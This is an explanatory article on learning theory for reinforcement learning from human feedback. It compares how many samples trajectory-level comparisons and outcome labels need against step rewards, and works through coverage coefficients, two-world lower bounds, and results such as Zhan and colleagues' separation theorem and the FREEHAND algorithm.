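# How Many More Samples Does Learning from Trajectory-Level Human Feedback Need than Learning from Step Rewards?

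## What is being compared when trajectory feedback is said to cost more than step rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. For many tasks, nobody can write down a reward that captures what they want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers of language models rely on heavily, replaces the written reward with people's judgements of the system's behaviour. People usually judge a finished answer or a completed run rather than single decisions, either by rating it or by saying which of two they prefer. A trajectory is the full record of one run, from the first decision to the last. For a language model, it is the prompt and the complete response.

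Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that most analyses of learning from stored data assume the learner sees a reward after every action, while many real records show only whether a task succeeded, a checker accepted a proof, or a patient recovered. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, describe significant spending on labels for every step, driven partly by the belief that learning from feedback on whole trajectories is fundamentally harder. Because this belief is about how much data a learner needs, researchers can test it mathematically by keeping the task, the goal and the stored trajectories the same, changing only the labels, and working out how many more trajectories the learner needs.

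### A task with two steps

Theorists model the task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a number of steps H (the horizon), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is Markov if the choice depends only on the current state and step.

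The smallest useful example has one state, two actions, a and b, and H = 2. At the first step, the reward is 0.9 for a and 0.4 for b. At the second, it is 0.6 for a and 0.3 for b. Four trajectories are possible, and the return of each is the sum of its step rewards.

| Trajectory | Step rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| a, then a | 0.9, 0.6 | 1.5 |
| a, then b | 0.9, 0.3 | 1.2 |
| b, then a | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.0 |
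| b, then b | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.7 |

A policy's value is its expected return. Playing a twice is worth 1.5 and tossing a fair coin at each step is worth 1.1, so a learner that ends up with the coin-tossing policy has a loss of 0.4 relative to the best policy. The sample complexity is the number n of labelled trajectories (or labelled pairs) needed to bring this loss below a chosen ε.

Returns here range from 0 to H, as in Ren and Xie, but Jia and colleagues scale rewards so that a trajectory's return is at most 1. This matters when comparing theorems. With H = 20, a loss of 0.05 on their scale is a loss of 1 on the scale used here, and a sample count proportional to 1/ε² changes by a factor of H², or 400, even though the problem is the same.

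Suppose now that the stored trajectory is a, then b. With step rewards, the learner sees 0.9 and 0.3 separately, perhaps with noise. With an outcome label, the learner sees one number whose average is 1.2. With a preference, the learner sees this trajectory beside another one and a single bit for which of the two a person liked better. To connect that bit to returns, most papers assume the Bradley-Terry model:

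P(τ preferred to τ′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(τ) − R(τ′))))

where R is the return. Equal returns give a fair coin. The best and worst trajectories in the table differ by 0.8, so people would prefer the better one about 69% of the time, and a difference of 5 would raise that to 99.3%. Ren and Xie also include a constant that multiplies the difference and sets how sharp the judgements are. It is 1 here.

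With unlimited records of all four trajectories, the coarser labels hide little that matters. Outcome labels reveal the four returns, and subtracting 1.0 from 1.5 shows that a beats b by 0.5 at the first step. They don't reveal whether the first-step rewards are 0.9 and 0.4 or 1.0 and 0.5, because raising both by 0.1 and lowering both second-step rewards by 0.1 leaves every return unchanged. This doesn't affect which policy is best, because every policy collects exactly one reward from each step. Preferences also hide the overall level of returns, but Ren and Xie note that this doesn't change which policy is best either. So the coarser labels can make learning harder only when there are too few records, or the wrong ones.

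Here n counts trajectories, and a trajectory has H labels with step rewards but only one with trajectory feedback. An annotator who marks every step may do H times the work, so needing fewer trajectories does not necessarily mean less work. The subtraction above also assumed additive reward, meaning that a trajectory's score is the sum of its step rewards. Suppose a person gives 1 to two-step runs that repeat an action and 0 to the rest. No step rewards can produce these scores, because additivity would require aa and bb to have the same total score as ab and ba, but the totals are 2 and 0. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow scores of this kind, for which the best policy may have to remember its earlier actions.

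### Why a fixed dataset has to cover the target

In offline learning, the learner has a fixed set of labelled trajectories from a logging policy (or a mixture of policies) and cannot collect more. The goal is to learn a policy that performs about as well as a target policy, usually the best one.

If the logging policy never plays a at the second step, the records look exactly the same whether a earns 0 there or 1. More records of the same sort do not help. If it plays a there once in a hundred runs, the learner can find out, but only about one record in a hundred bears on the question. A coverage coefficient measures how bad the mismatch is. The one standard in offline theory compares visits to single state-action pairs:

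C_step = max over h, s, a of P_target(s_h = s, a_h = a) / P_log(s_h = s, a_h = a)

The other compares whole trajectories:

C_traj = max over τ of P_target(τ) / P_log(τ)

A value of 1 means the data match the target perfectly, and large values mean poor coverage. In the preference setting, each record holds two trajectories. Ren and Xie draw both from the same logging policy, while Zhan and colleagues allow two different sources and compute these ratios against one of them.

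Jia and colleagues explain why C_step never exceeds C_traj. The probability of playing a at the first step is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that begin with a, and a ratio of two sums cannot exceed the largest of the individual ratios. For example, a target policy might always play a, while the logging policy picks a or b with equal probability at each of two steps. The trajectory aa then has probability 1 under the target and 1/4 under the logging policy, a ratio of 4, and the trajectory ab has a ratio of 0. Playing a at the first step has probability 1 under the target and 1/2 under the logging policy, a ratio of 2.

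The gap widens quickly with the horizon. Suppose the target always plays a, and the logging policy plays a with probability 1/C at every step, independently. The ratio at each step is 1/(1/C), so C_step = C. The logging policy produces the all-a trajectory with probability (1/C)^H, so C_traj = C^H. With C = 2 and H = 20, the two coefficients are 2 and 1,048,576. In a dataset of about a million runs, half a million contain the target action at any given step, but on average only one contains it at all twenty, and there is a 37% chance that none does.

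Zhan and colleagues state the same contrast, C against C^H, as a proposition. The dataset in their proof omits a trajectory that the target follows, which makes C_traj infinite, so the product calculation supports their figure better. Their dataset does show that C_traj can be infinite even when C_step is small. If half the records in the two-step task are ab and half are ba, each action appears half the time at each step and C_step is 2, but C_traj is infinite for a target that follows aa, because aa never occurs.

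A huge C_traj is a property of the data, and it raises the number of samples needed only if the learner has to see the target's trajectories whole. Sometimes the learner can infer a missing trajectory's return from others. If reward is additive and the other three trajectories are labeled, the return of aa is 1.2 + 1.0 − 0.7 = 1.5, even if aa never appears in the data. Much of the disagreement in this literature is over when such reconstruction works and how many samples it takes.

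Papers also differ in which policies the data must cover. Single-policy coverage requires the data to cover only the target policy, while all-policy coverage takes the worst coefficient over every policy the learner might output. If the logging policy plays a 90% of the time, C_step is 1.11 for the policy that always plays a and 10 for the one that always plays b, so the all-policy value is 10. Over two steps, the values of C_traj are 1.23 and 100. Methods that fit one reward estimate and then optimise against it tend to need all-policy coverage, because the optimiser may choose a rarely logged policy whose estimated reward is too high by accident. Pessimistic methods guard against this by evaluating each policy under an unfavourable reward function that still fits the data, so covering the target can be enough. A theorem that assumes all-policy coverage is therefore weaker than one with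 the same formula under single-policy coverage.

### What a lower bound claims

An upper bound shows that a certain number of samples is enough for a particular algorithm. A minimax lower bound applies to every possible algorithm. For a given class of problems and a given number of samples n, it shows that every algorithm has at least a certain expected loss on at least one problem in the class, though that problem may differ between algorithms.

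This is a worst-case claim, so an algorithm could still do well on many or even most problems in the class, as the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes. The claim also depends on the class, since a larger one can include harder problems. To show that trajectory feedback needs more samples than step rewards, one needs a lower bound for trajectory feedback that exceeds an upper bound for step rewards, on the same class of problems and under the same coverage assumption. A high lower bound for trajectory feedback is not enough on its own, because the task could be hard with any labels.

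Most of the lower bounds at issue rest on an argument with two worlds, named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam. Choose two problems, world 0 and world 1, such that no policy does well in both: whatever policy the learner picks, its loss in world 0 plus its loss in world 1 comes to at least Δ. The learner sees only the dataset, so a given dataset leads to the same choice in either world. Call the probabilities of a dataset D in the two worlds P0(D) and P1(D). The larger of the two expected losses is at least their average, and replacing both probabilities by the smaller one can only reduce that average. Hence

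worst expected loss ≥ (Δ/2) × (sum over D of the smaller of P0(D) and P1(D))

The sum measures how much the data distributions of the two worlds overlap. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if a single dataset is always enough to tell which world produced it.

Computing the overlap directly is awkward for n records, so proofs go through the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, which is the average of ln(P0/P1) when the data come from world 0. It is zero exactly when the two distributions agree, and for independent records it adds up, so n records have divergence n·KL, with KL now standing for the value of one record. An inequality due to Bretagnolle and Huber says that the overlap is at least half of exp(−n·KL). *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (2023) sets out both ingredients as lemmas, and together they give

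worst expected loss ≥ (Δ/4) × exp(−n·KL)

The formula can be applied to a version of the two-step task in which each step reward is 0 or 1, decided by a coin toss. At the first step both actions use a fair coin, so the choice doesn't matter. At the second step b uses a fair coin, while a gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55 in one world and 0.45 in the other. A policy that plays a at the second step with probability p loses 0.05 × (1 − p) in the first world and 0.05 × p in the second, and these losses sum to Δ = 0.05 for every p. If the learner sees step rewards, each record with a at the second step contributes a divergence of about 0.020. After 50 such records n·KL is about 1, and every algorithm still has an expected loss of at least 0.0046 in one of the worlds.

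If the coins are fixed, the bound soon becomes negligible as n grows, so the proof chooses the worlds after n is known. If the payout probabilities are 1/2 plus or minus δ, the KL divergence is close to 8δ². Setting δ near 1/√(8n) keeps n·KL near 1, and the bound becomes roughly 0.03/√n. Getting the loss below ε therefore requires a number of records proportional to 1/ε², so halving the permitted loss quadruples the data needed. The same 1/ε² appears in nearly every result in this area.

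The constants are much less reliable than the exponents. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* uses a closely related argument to prove that telling a fair coin from one with a 55% chance of heads, with 99% reliability either way, takes more than 25 flips. A standard normal approximation puts the actual number near 2,200. Lower bounds of this type are useful for seeing how the number of samples needed grows with the horizon, the coverage and the accuracy, but they are poor guides to how many comparisons to collect.

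The kind of feedback affects the formula only through KL. In the coin task, an outcome label is the total of the two tosses. A total of 1 is equally likely in both worlds and so carries no information, which halves the divergence per record to about 0.010. For preferences, the most useful pair is two trajectories with the same first action and different second actions. Their expected returns differ by 0.05, and which one is better depends on the world. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person prefers the better one only 51.25% of the time, so the divergence is about 0.00125. With the same worlds and possible losses, n·KL reaches 1 after about 50 records with step rewards, 100 with outcome labels and 800 with preferences.

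Those are constant factors in a task with two steps, and the dispute is over how they grow with H. If the divergence per record between a pair of worlds shrinks exponentially with H, the number of records needed must grow exponentially. If the divergence is exactly zero under trajectory feedback, the exponential factor stays at 1 for every n, and the loss in at least one of the worlds is at least Δ/4 however large the dataset is. Zhan and colleagues build such a pair and conclude that trajectory feedback is intrinsically harder to learn from.

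## Can trajectory comparisons teach nothing even when every step is covered?

For some datasets they can. Theorem 2 of Zhan and colleagues is about problems in which the reward is additive and C_step, measured against the best policy, is at most C. For any C above 1 and any horizon of at least two steps, they prove that every algorithm has, on some problem of this kind,

expected loss ≥ constant × min(C − 1, 1)

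The number of comparisons n does not appear on the right-hand side, so the lower bound on the loss is the same for ten million comparisons as for ten. The bound holds even if the learner knows the distribution the trajectories came from. The horizon has to be at least 2 because a one-step trajectory is a single action, so comparing trajectories would be the same as comparing actions.

### Two worlds with the same records

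The construction needs one state, two actions (again a and b) and, in its shortest form, two steps. For C of at least 2, each trajectory in a pair is b then a with probability 1/C, and a then b with probability 1 − 1/C. In world 1, a earns 1 at each step and b earns 0. In world 2, the rewards are swapped.

| Trajectory | Share of records | Step rewards, world 1 | Return, world 1 | Step rewards, world 2 | Return, world 2 |
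|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then a | 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| a, then b | 1 − 1/C | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| b, then a | 1/C | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| b, then b | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |

The best policy always plays a in world 1 and always plays b in world 2. Neither aa nor bb occurs in the records, so C_traj is infinite in both worlds.

C_step is finite and equals C in both worlds. In world 1, the target plays a at both steps with probability 1. The records contain a with probability 1 − 1/C at the first step, which gives a ratio of C/(C − 1), and with probability 1/C at the second step, which gives a ratio of C. Because C is at least 2, C/(C − 1) is at most 2, so the larger ratio is C. In world 2, the target plays b, and the same two ratios appear in the opposite order. With C = 4, for example, the ratios are 4 and 1.33.

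Setting C = 2 gives the even mix of ab and ba described earlier. No single-state dataset can cover both worlds' best policies better, because each record contains only one action, a or b, at each step. The problem is therefore not that the logging policy rarely took the right action.

Suppose a policy plays a with probability p at the first step and with overall probability q at the second. In world 1 its expected return is p + q, so it loses 2 − p − q relative to the best policy. In world 2 its expected return is (1 − p) + (1 − q), so it loses p + q. The two losses sum to 2 for every policy, including those that remember their first action, so Δ = 2 in the notation of the two-world argument.

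Finally, the comparisons. Each pair consists of ab and ba, or of two copies of one of them. All of these trajectories have a return of 1 in both worlds, so the difference in returns is always 0 and the Bradley-Terry probability is always 1/2. The person's answers are fair coin flips in world 1 and fair coin flips in world 2. The trajectories also have the same distribution in both, so the divergence per record is exactly zero and

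worst expected loss ≥ (Δ/4) × exp(−n·0) = 2/4 = 1/2

This figure appears in the proof by Zhan and colleagues. The bound in terms of overlap is tighter. The overlap here is 1, so the worst expected loss is at least Δ/2 = 1. This bound is exact, because a learner that ignores every label and always plays ab loses 1 in each world. That learner's return is 1, the same as every recorded run's, so no learner can use these comparisons to guarantee any improvement on the records.

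For longer horizons, Zhan and colleagues put the same construction in the last two steps. The earlier steps have no reward, and the records contain only a at those earlier steps. The bound therefore doesn't grow with H. Repeating the two-step pattern H/2 times would make it grow. Every recorded run would then have a return of H/2 in both worlds, and C_step would still be C. Any learner's losses in the two worlds would sum to H, so it would lose at least H/2 in one of them.

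With step rewards, a single record is enough to identify the world. If the record is ab with rewards 1 and 0, the learner is in world 1, and if the rewards are 0 and 1, it is in world 2. A record of ba is just as informative. After one trajectory, the learner can play the best policy.

Jia and colleagues report that existing algorithms can also learn from step rewards on the whole class of problems. When the data cover the best policy, these algorithms need a number of samples proportional to C_step/ε², ignoring factors that depend on the horizon and the size of the function classes. With the same coverage and enough data, step rewards can therefore bring the loss down to any level, while trajectory comparisons sometimes cannot.

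### What the comparisons cannot determine

Most lower bounds in this field limit how fast the loss falls as data accumulate. Zhan and colleagues also prove such a bound in their Theorem 3, where the loss falls no faster than 1/√n when the data cover the target's whole trajectories. Their Theorem 2 instead describes a failure of identification, in which two different problems produce exactly the same distribution of data, so collecting more data of the same kind does not help distinguish them.

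A little algebra shows what is missing. Let d1 be the reward for a minus the reward for b at the first step, and d2 the same difference at the second. Going from ba to ab replaces b with a at the first step, which adds d1 to the return, and replaces a with b at the second, which subtracts d2. Hence

return of ab − return of ba = d1 − d2

Comparisons between ab and ba can reveal only d1 − d2, but the best policy depends on the signs of d1 and d2 separately. Both are +1 in world 1 and −1 in world 2, so d1 − d2 is 0 in both worlds. It is also 0 in any other world where a beats b by the same amount at both steps, or loses by the same amount at both. After 10,000 comparisons between ab and ba, a learner could be confident that their returns differ by less than about 0.04 and still not know which action to play.

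Jia and colleagues describe the general danger as large errors of opposite sign that cancel in a trajectory's total. A learner that mistakes world 2 for world 1 overestimates each a by 1 and underestimates each b by 1. These errors cancel on ab and ba, the only trajectories the learner has seen. On aa, the trajectory it would choose, they add up to 2.

The result does not depend on a preference being a single bit. Outcome labels fail in the same way, because both recorded trajectories get a label of 1 in both worlds. A more accurate judge would not help either, because there is no difference in returns to detect.

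This failure depends on the two recorded trajectories having similar returns. Suppose step rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a very large number of comparisons has shown that the return of ab exceeds that of ba by D. Let d1 and d2 be the reward of a minus the reward of b at the first and second steps. Since d1 = D + d2 and d2 is at least −1, d1 is at least D − 1. If D is 1 or more, a is therefore at least as good as b at the first step. Likewise, b is at least as good as a at the second, so the learner can be sure that ab is a best policy. If D is between 0 and 1, the return of ab is at most 1 − D below that of the best policy.

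No learner can guarantee less than 1 − D. This follows from applying the two-world argument to one world with d1 = 1 and d2 = 1 − D and another with d1 = D − 1 and d2 = −1. The worlds in Theorem 2 have D = 0, the least favourable value. Comparisons of the same two recorded trajectories can therefore range from useless to fully sufficient, depending on the rewards.

A small amount of different data would also solve the problem. Suppose the dataset included some runs of bb, which has a return of 0 in world 1 and 2 in world 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person comparing ab with bb would prefer ab 73% of the time in world 1 and 27% of the time in world 2. The majority of 21 such comparisons would identify the right world about 99% of the time. In world 1, the learner could then infer that aa is best without having seen it, even though C_traj would still be infinite.

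### When step coverage is better than 2

The single-state construction fails when C is below 2. Covering the best policies of both worlds would require each of the two actions to appear in at least 1/C of the records at each step. That is more than half of the records, and two actions cannot both appear in more than half.

Zhan and colleagues avoid this by adding a second state. Each run starts in state s1 with probability C − 1 or in state s2 with probability 2 − C, and stays there. In s1 the two worlds differ as before. In s2 they are identical. The only reward there is 1 for playing a at the last step, and the recorded runs play a at every step.

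In the example with C = 1.5, the task starts in each state half the time. The records are split equally among ab in s1, ba in s1, and aa in s2. The target visits each of its state-action pairs with probability 1/2 and the records contain each with probability 1/3, so every ratio is 1.5. Every recorded run has a return of 1 in both worlds, so the comparisons are again fair coin flips.

The confusion affects only runs that start in s1, so the two losses sum to at least 2(C − 1), which is 1 in this example. The worst expected loss is then at least C − 1, or 0.5. Zhan and colleagues give half this bound, for the same reason as before. Two thirds of the records start in s1, although the task starts there only half the time. Their setting allows this mismatch because the dataset may follow any distribution over trajectories.

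The bound necessarily shrinks to zero as C approaches 1. When C_step is 1, the records contain each state-action pair exactly as often as the target visits it, so a learner can match the target without any labels by copying the recorded actions.

### How later work has used the theorem

Zhan and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. To their knowledge, they were the first to show a theoretical separation between standard and preference-based offline reinforcement learning.

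Later papers have taken the lower bound as a general fact about preferences. In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kang and Oh (2025) propose APPO, an algorithm that avoids some computations that made earlier methods impractical. They read the lower bound as showing that trajectory coverage is essential, and that preference-based offline learning is strictly harder than standard offline learning, for which step coverage is enough. They cite it to support their assumption that C_traj is finite. The number of labelled comparisons in their guarantee grows with the square of C_traj, which is about a trillion in the earlier 20-step example, where C_traj is about a million.

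*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites Zhan and colleagues for a milder point, that the coverage term for rewards can be very large because preferences depend on full trajectories. One of the two methods it studies asks for preferences between stored trajectories. The other estimates how the environment behaves from the stored data, simulates new trajectories, and asks for preferences between those. In the two-step task, a simulation could produce aa or bb, and comparing either with a recorded run would distinguish the two worlds.

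Kang and Oh call trajectory coverage "essential", which is stronger than what Theorem 2 proves. The theorem shows that step coverage is not always sufficient, but not that trajectory coverage is necessary. In the example with bb added, the learner succeeds without trajectory coverage. Theorem 3 of Zhan and colleagues does contain C_traj, but for horizons above 1 its proof uses trajectory scores that no step rewards can reproduce, whereas Kang and Oh assume additive reward.

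Zhan and colleagues are more cautious in their own summary. They write that per-step coverage cannot replace trajectory coverage "without additional assumptions, such as on the reward structure". Their example is puzzling, because the rewards in Theorem 2 are already additive. Any assumption that restores learning under per-step coverage would have to go beyond additivity.

Jia and colleagues, and later Ren and Xie, also assume additive reward, and they prove that trajectory labels can be enough with step coverage alone. Their results and Theorem 2 can all be correct only if they apply to different kinds of data. The records in Theorem 2 are unusual because their two actions are perfectly anticorrelated. When the first action is a, the second is b, and vice versa, even though the state is always the same.

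## How many comparisons are needed when the target trajectories are covered?

In Theorem 2, the records never contain the trajectory that the best policy follows. When C_traj is finite, every trajectory that the target policy can produce also occurs in the data, though perhaps rarely. Zhan and colleagues prove that in that case their algorithm, FREEHAND, comes within any ε of the target if it has enough comparisons.

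### From comparisons to a policy

FREEHAND starts with a class of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. Each candidate gives every trajectory a score between 0 and r_max. In the basic version, the learner already knows the probability of each next state, so it needs the comparisons only to work out the scores.

For each candidate, the algorithm computes how probable the recorded answers would be under the Bradley-Terry model. The candidate that makes them most probable is the maximum-likelihood fit. Others may fit almost as well, so FREEHAND keeps every candidate whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of the best. The margin grows with the logarithm of the class size, and it is wide enough that the true reward function very probably survives. FREEHAND then chooses the policy that maximises

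min over surviving r of (expected score of the policy − expected score of the reference)

where both expectations use the candidate r. The reference is a known distribution over trajectories, and Zhan and colleagues recommend one of the two sources of the recorded pairs. It is there because comparisons reveal only differences in score. Without it, a candidate could make a policy look bad just by lowering the score of every trajectory.

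For example, suppose FREEHAND has the records from Theorem 2, the class contains only the two worlds, and the reference is the recorded runs, which return 1 in both worlds. Always playing a scores 1 above the reference in world 1 and 1 below it in world 2, so its worst case is −1. Playing a then b has a worst case of 0, and no policy does better. FREEHAND therefore gets the same return as the recorded runs. More generally, if the reference is one of the data sources, the policy it chooses is very probably at least as good as that source.

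The true reward function has not been ruled out, so the chosen policy's true value is at least as high as its worst-case value. That worst-case value is at least as high as the target's, because FREEHAND chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. The chosen policy therefore falls short of the target by at most the difference between the target's true and worst-case values, with all values measured relative to the reference. Errors about other policies don't affect this bound, so the data need to cover only the target.

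Theorem 1 turns this into a sample size. Ignoring constants, FREEHAND needs

n ≈ C_r² × κ² × log(class size) / ε²

comparisons. C_r measures coverage, and κ measures how hard it is to infer scores from preferences. For infinite classes, a standard measure of complexity replaces the class size. For scores that are linear in d known features, its logarithm is roughly proportional to d.

The final maximisation is computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest an approximation that replaces the set of survivors with a penalty for fitting the answers badly. If the learner must also estimate the transition probabilities, the bound on the loss gains a second term, which depends on coverage of single steps and does not contain κ.

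### Coverage measured by reward errors

For a candidate r, let e(τ) be the true score of trajectory τ minus the score under r. Then C_r is the largest value, over all candidates, of

(average of e(τ) − e(τ′), with τ from the target and τ′ from the reference) / (root mean square of e(τ) − e(τ′) over recorded pairs)

or 0 if that is negative. A large C_r means that a candidate can fit the recorded pairs well and still be badly wrong about the target.

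When the reference supplies the second trajectory in each pair, C_r is at most √C_traj. The average in the numerator is at most the root mean square of the same differences, with τ still drawn from the target. Each trajectory is at most C_traj times as likely under the target as under the data, so the root mean square under the target is at most √C_traj times the root mean square under the data.

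C_r can be much smaller than this if the reward class has structure. In the 20-step task, the target always plays a and the logging policy picks a or b with equal probability at each step, so C_traj is 1,048,576. Assume the reward is additive, and suppose a candidate reward function misjudges the advantage of a over b by the same amount e at every step. The all-a run contains ten more a's than the average recorded run, so the numerator is 10e. The number of a's in two recorded runs differs by √10 in root mean square, so the denominator is √10 × e. The ratio is √10, which is the largest that any pattern of errors can produce, so C_r² is 10.

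If a candidate could instead assign any score to any trajectory, it could be wrong about only the all-a run, and C_r² would be about 524,000. Additivity rules out such isolated errors because a mistake about one step changes the score of every trajectory that contains it.

C_r can be finite even when C_traj is infinite. Suppose that ab, ba and bb each make up a third of the records in the two-step task, and the target follows aa. C_traj is infinite because aa never appears in the records, but C_r is 2. If the records contain only ab and ba, as in Theorem 2, C_r is infinite too.

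### A lower bound that also holds for single decisions

Theorem 3 limits what any algorithm can achieve when the target's trajectories are covered. Among problems with C_traj at most C, Zhan and colleagues show that every algorithm has, on some problem,

expected loss ≥ constant × min(C − 1, √((C − 1)/n))

For C of at least 2, the proof uses one state and two distinct recorded trajectories. A fraction 1/C of the records take action a at every step, and the rest take action b at every step. The all-a trajectory scores 1/2 + x in world 1 and 1/2 − x in world 2, and every other trajectory scores 1/2 in both. A policy that produces the all-a trajectory with probability p loses (1 − p)x in world 1 and px in world 2. These losses sum to x for every p, so Δ = x.

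A comparison helps only if it pairs an all-a run with an all-b run, and slightly fewer than 2/C of the recorded pairs do. The divergence of such a comparison is about x²/2, so the average divergence per record is about x²/C. Setting x = √(C/n) keeps n·KL near 1, and the two-world bound then gives a loss of at least about 0.09 × √(C/n). Zhan and colleagues bound the divergence more loosely and get about 0.05 × √(C/n). When C is below 2, they add a second state in which the two worlds agree, as in Theorem 2.

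With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, C/ε² is 40,000, but this ignores constants, which are large here. A normal approximation for the two worlds in the proof gives a required number near 2,300, of which only about 46 compare an all-a run with an all-b run. The constants in the written proof are even weaker. Because x cannot exceed 1/2, its final formula never gives a loss above 0.046, which is below the ε in this example. FREEHAND's upper bound is about a million for scores between 0 and 1, before including the logarithm and constant. The upper and lower bounds both grow in proportion to C_traj/ε² in the worst case.

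Zhan and colleagues conclude that the dependence on C_traj is necessary. But the theorem also holds at H = 1, where C_step equals C_traj and trajectory feedback is the same as step feedback. The bound reflects how rarely the data contain the action in question and cannot reflect a difference between the two kinds of feedback. Learning from noisy rewards of 0 or 1 with the same averages would also require a number of records that scales as C/ε², though about eight times fewer.

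The proof's scores are not additive for longer horizons, but one can restore additivity by putting the one-step problem at the end of a longer run in which no earlier step earns a reward and the recorded trajectories always take action a before the final step. Theorem 3 therefore shows that poor coverage increases the number of comparisons needed under additive reward. C_step and C_traj both equal C again in this construction, so the theorem doesn't show that the relevant coverage is that of whole trajectories.

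### Why the best-fitting reward is not enough

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) had already studied linear rewards in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. In their main setting, a person compares responses to a prompt, and each response counts as a single action. Its reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the learner has to estimate the weights. For a language model, the features might come from the network's last layer.

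Their coverage coefficient compares the target's average features with how much the recorded pairs vary in the same direction. If this coefficient is at most Λ, a pessimistic version of maximum likelihood has a loss of order Λ√(d/n), multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of scores. They also prove that no algorithm can beat order Λ√(d/n) on every problem of this kind if d exceeds 6, Λ is at least 2 and n is large enough. Reaching a loss of ε therefore takes on the order of dΛ²/ε² comparisons.

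Zhu and colleagues extend the upper bound to trajectories by summing the features of their steps, assuming the transition probabilities are known. Zhan and colleagues show that their own bound recovers this one up to logarithmic factors and also covers nonlinear reward classes.

Pessimism is essential to the upper bound. Suppose three responses, x, y and z, have true scores of 1, 0 and 0, and allowed scores range from −2 to 2. The data contain many comparisons of x with y but only one of z with y, which z wins half the time. When z wins, it has no losses in the data, so the maximum-likelihood fit gives it the highest allowed score. A learner that picks the response with the highest fitted score will then choose z. Choosing z instead of x loses 1, so the expected loss is about 0.5 however many times x and y are compared.

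A pessimistic learner would consider that z could also have a very low score. It has ample evidence that x is better than y, so it picks x.

Zhu and colleagues prove a separation of this kind with four actions. For every number of comparisons n above 1, the policy based on the maximum-likelihood fit has an expected loss of at least 0.1, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also simulated their example 100 times at each sample size, from 10 to 500 comparisons. The estimated weights approached the true ones in the directions that the data covered, but the maximum-likelihood policy remained poor, while the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero.

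### The price of near-certain comparisons

The remaining factor in Theorem 1, κ, comes from the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. Comparisons tell the learner how often one trajectory beats another. To turn an error in that frequency into an error in the score difference, the proof divides by the slope of the curve. The slope is 1/4 when two scores are equal and close to zero when one is far higher. κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope within the permitted range of scores:

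κ = 2 + exp(r_max) + exp(−r_max)

| Score range r_max | Chance that the best beats the worst | κ | κ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 26 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 490 million |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 490 million | 2.4 × 10^17 |

Suppose that x scores 10 more than a poor response z, and y scores 11 more. Then x loses to z about once in 22,000 comparisons, and y about once in 60,000. Telling x and y apart by comparing each with z would take a huge number of comparisons. If a person compared x and y directly, y would win 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons would usually be enough.

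Zhan and colleagues note that if the range of returns grows with H, κ can grow like exp(H). In the 20-step task, additivity reduced C_r² from about 524,000 to 10, but with returns between 0 and 20, κ² is 2.4 × 10^17, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. Jia and colleagues use a scale on which no return exceeds 1, which keeps κ near 5. But under the Bradley-Terry model without a multiplier, that scale means that people never prefer one trajectory to another more than 73% of the time. If their judgements are sharper than that, modelling them requires a multiplier, which brings back the exponential factor.

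κ is also a worst case. It uses the flattest part of the curve even if most recorded pairs have similar scores.

Judging single actions can reduce the number of comparisons needed. Zhan and colleagues consider comparisons in which a person judges two actions by the return each would lead to if the best policy took over afterwards. κ then depends on how much a single action can change the return. If one bad action lowers the return by at most 1, κ is about 5 even when returns range from 0 to 20. Their guarantee also assumes that near-ties between the best action and the others are uncommon.

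The lower bounds above don't show whether trajectory comparisons can avoid the exponential factor. In Theorem 3, the scores differ by at most 1/2, so κ is a small constant, and Zhu and colleagues' lower bound contains no exponential factor either.

The two-world argument shows that, for some fixed datasets, the number of comparisons needed does grow exponentially with r_max. Let half the records compare x with z and half compare y with z, with none comparing x with y. In one world the scores of x, y and z are 10, 9 and 0, and in the other they are 9, 10 and 0. Choosing the wrong one of x and y gives a loss of 1, but the divergence between the worlds is only about 0.000039 per record. After 25,000 comparisons, every algorithm still has an expected loss of at least 0.09 in one of the worlds. Raising the scores of x and y by 1 multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 2.7, so it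 grows like exp(r_max), more slowly than κ², which grows like exp(2·r_max). Poor coverage does not explain this growth, because C_traj is only 2 when measured against the source that supplies x and y.

When a learner can request new comparisons, the number it needs does not have to grow exponentially with the score range. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, report that every earlier bound for this online setting did grow exponentially, and that Xie and colleagues had conjectured in 2024 that this might be unavoidable. The 2025 paper's algorithm, SE-POPO, avoids it by improving the opponents, the responses that new ones are compared against. In each round, a fixed policy generates the opponents while the learner searches for responses that beat them. The policy learned in that round generates the opponents for the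 next.

The proof depends on how far a response's score is above its opponent's. If it is at most 1 higher, the response's shortfall from the best response is at most 20 × R_max times the difference between the two responses' chances of beating that opponent, where R_max is the width of the score range. Score differences can therefore be inferred from preferences without an exponential penalty, as long as the opponent is good enough. The initial opponent may be far too weak, but each round improves it by a constant amount, and about R_max rounds are enough.

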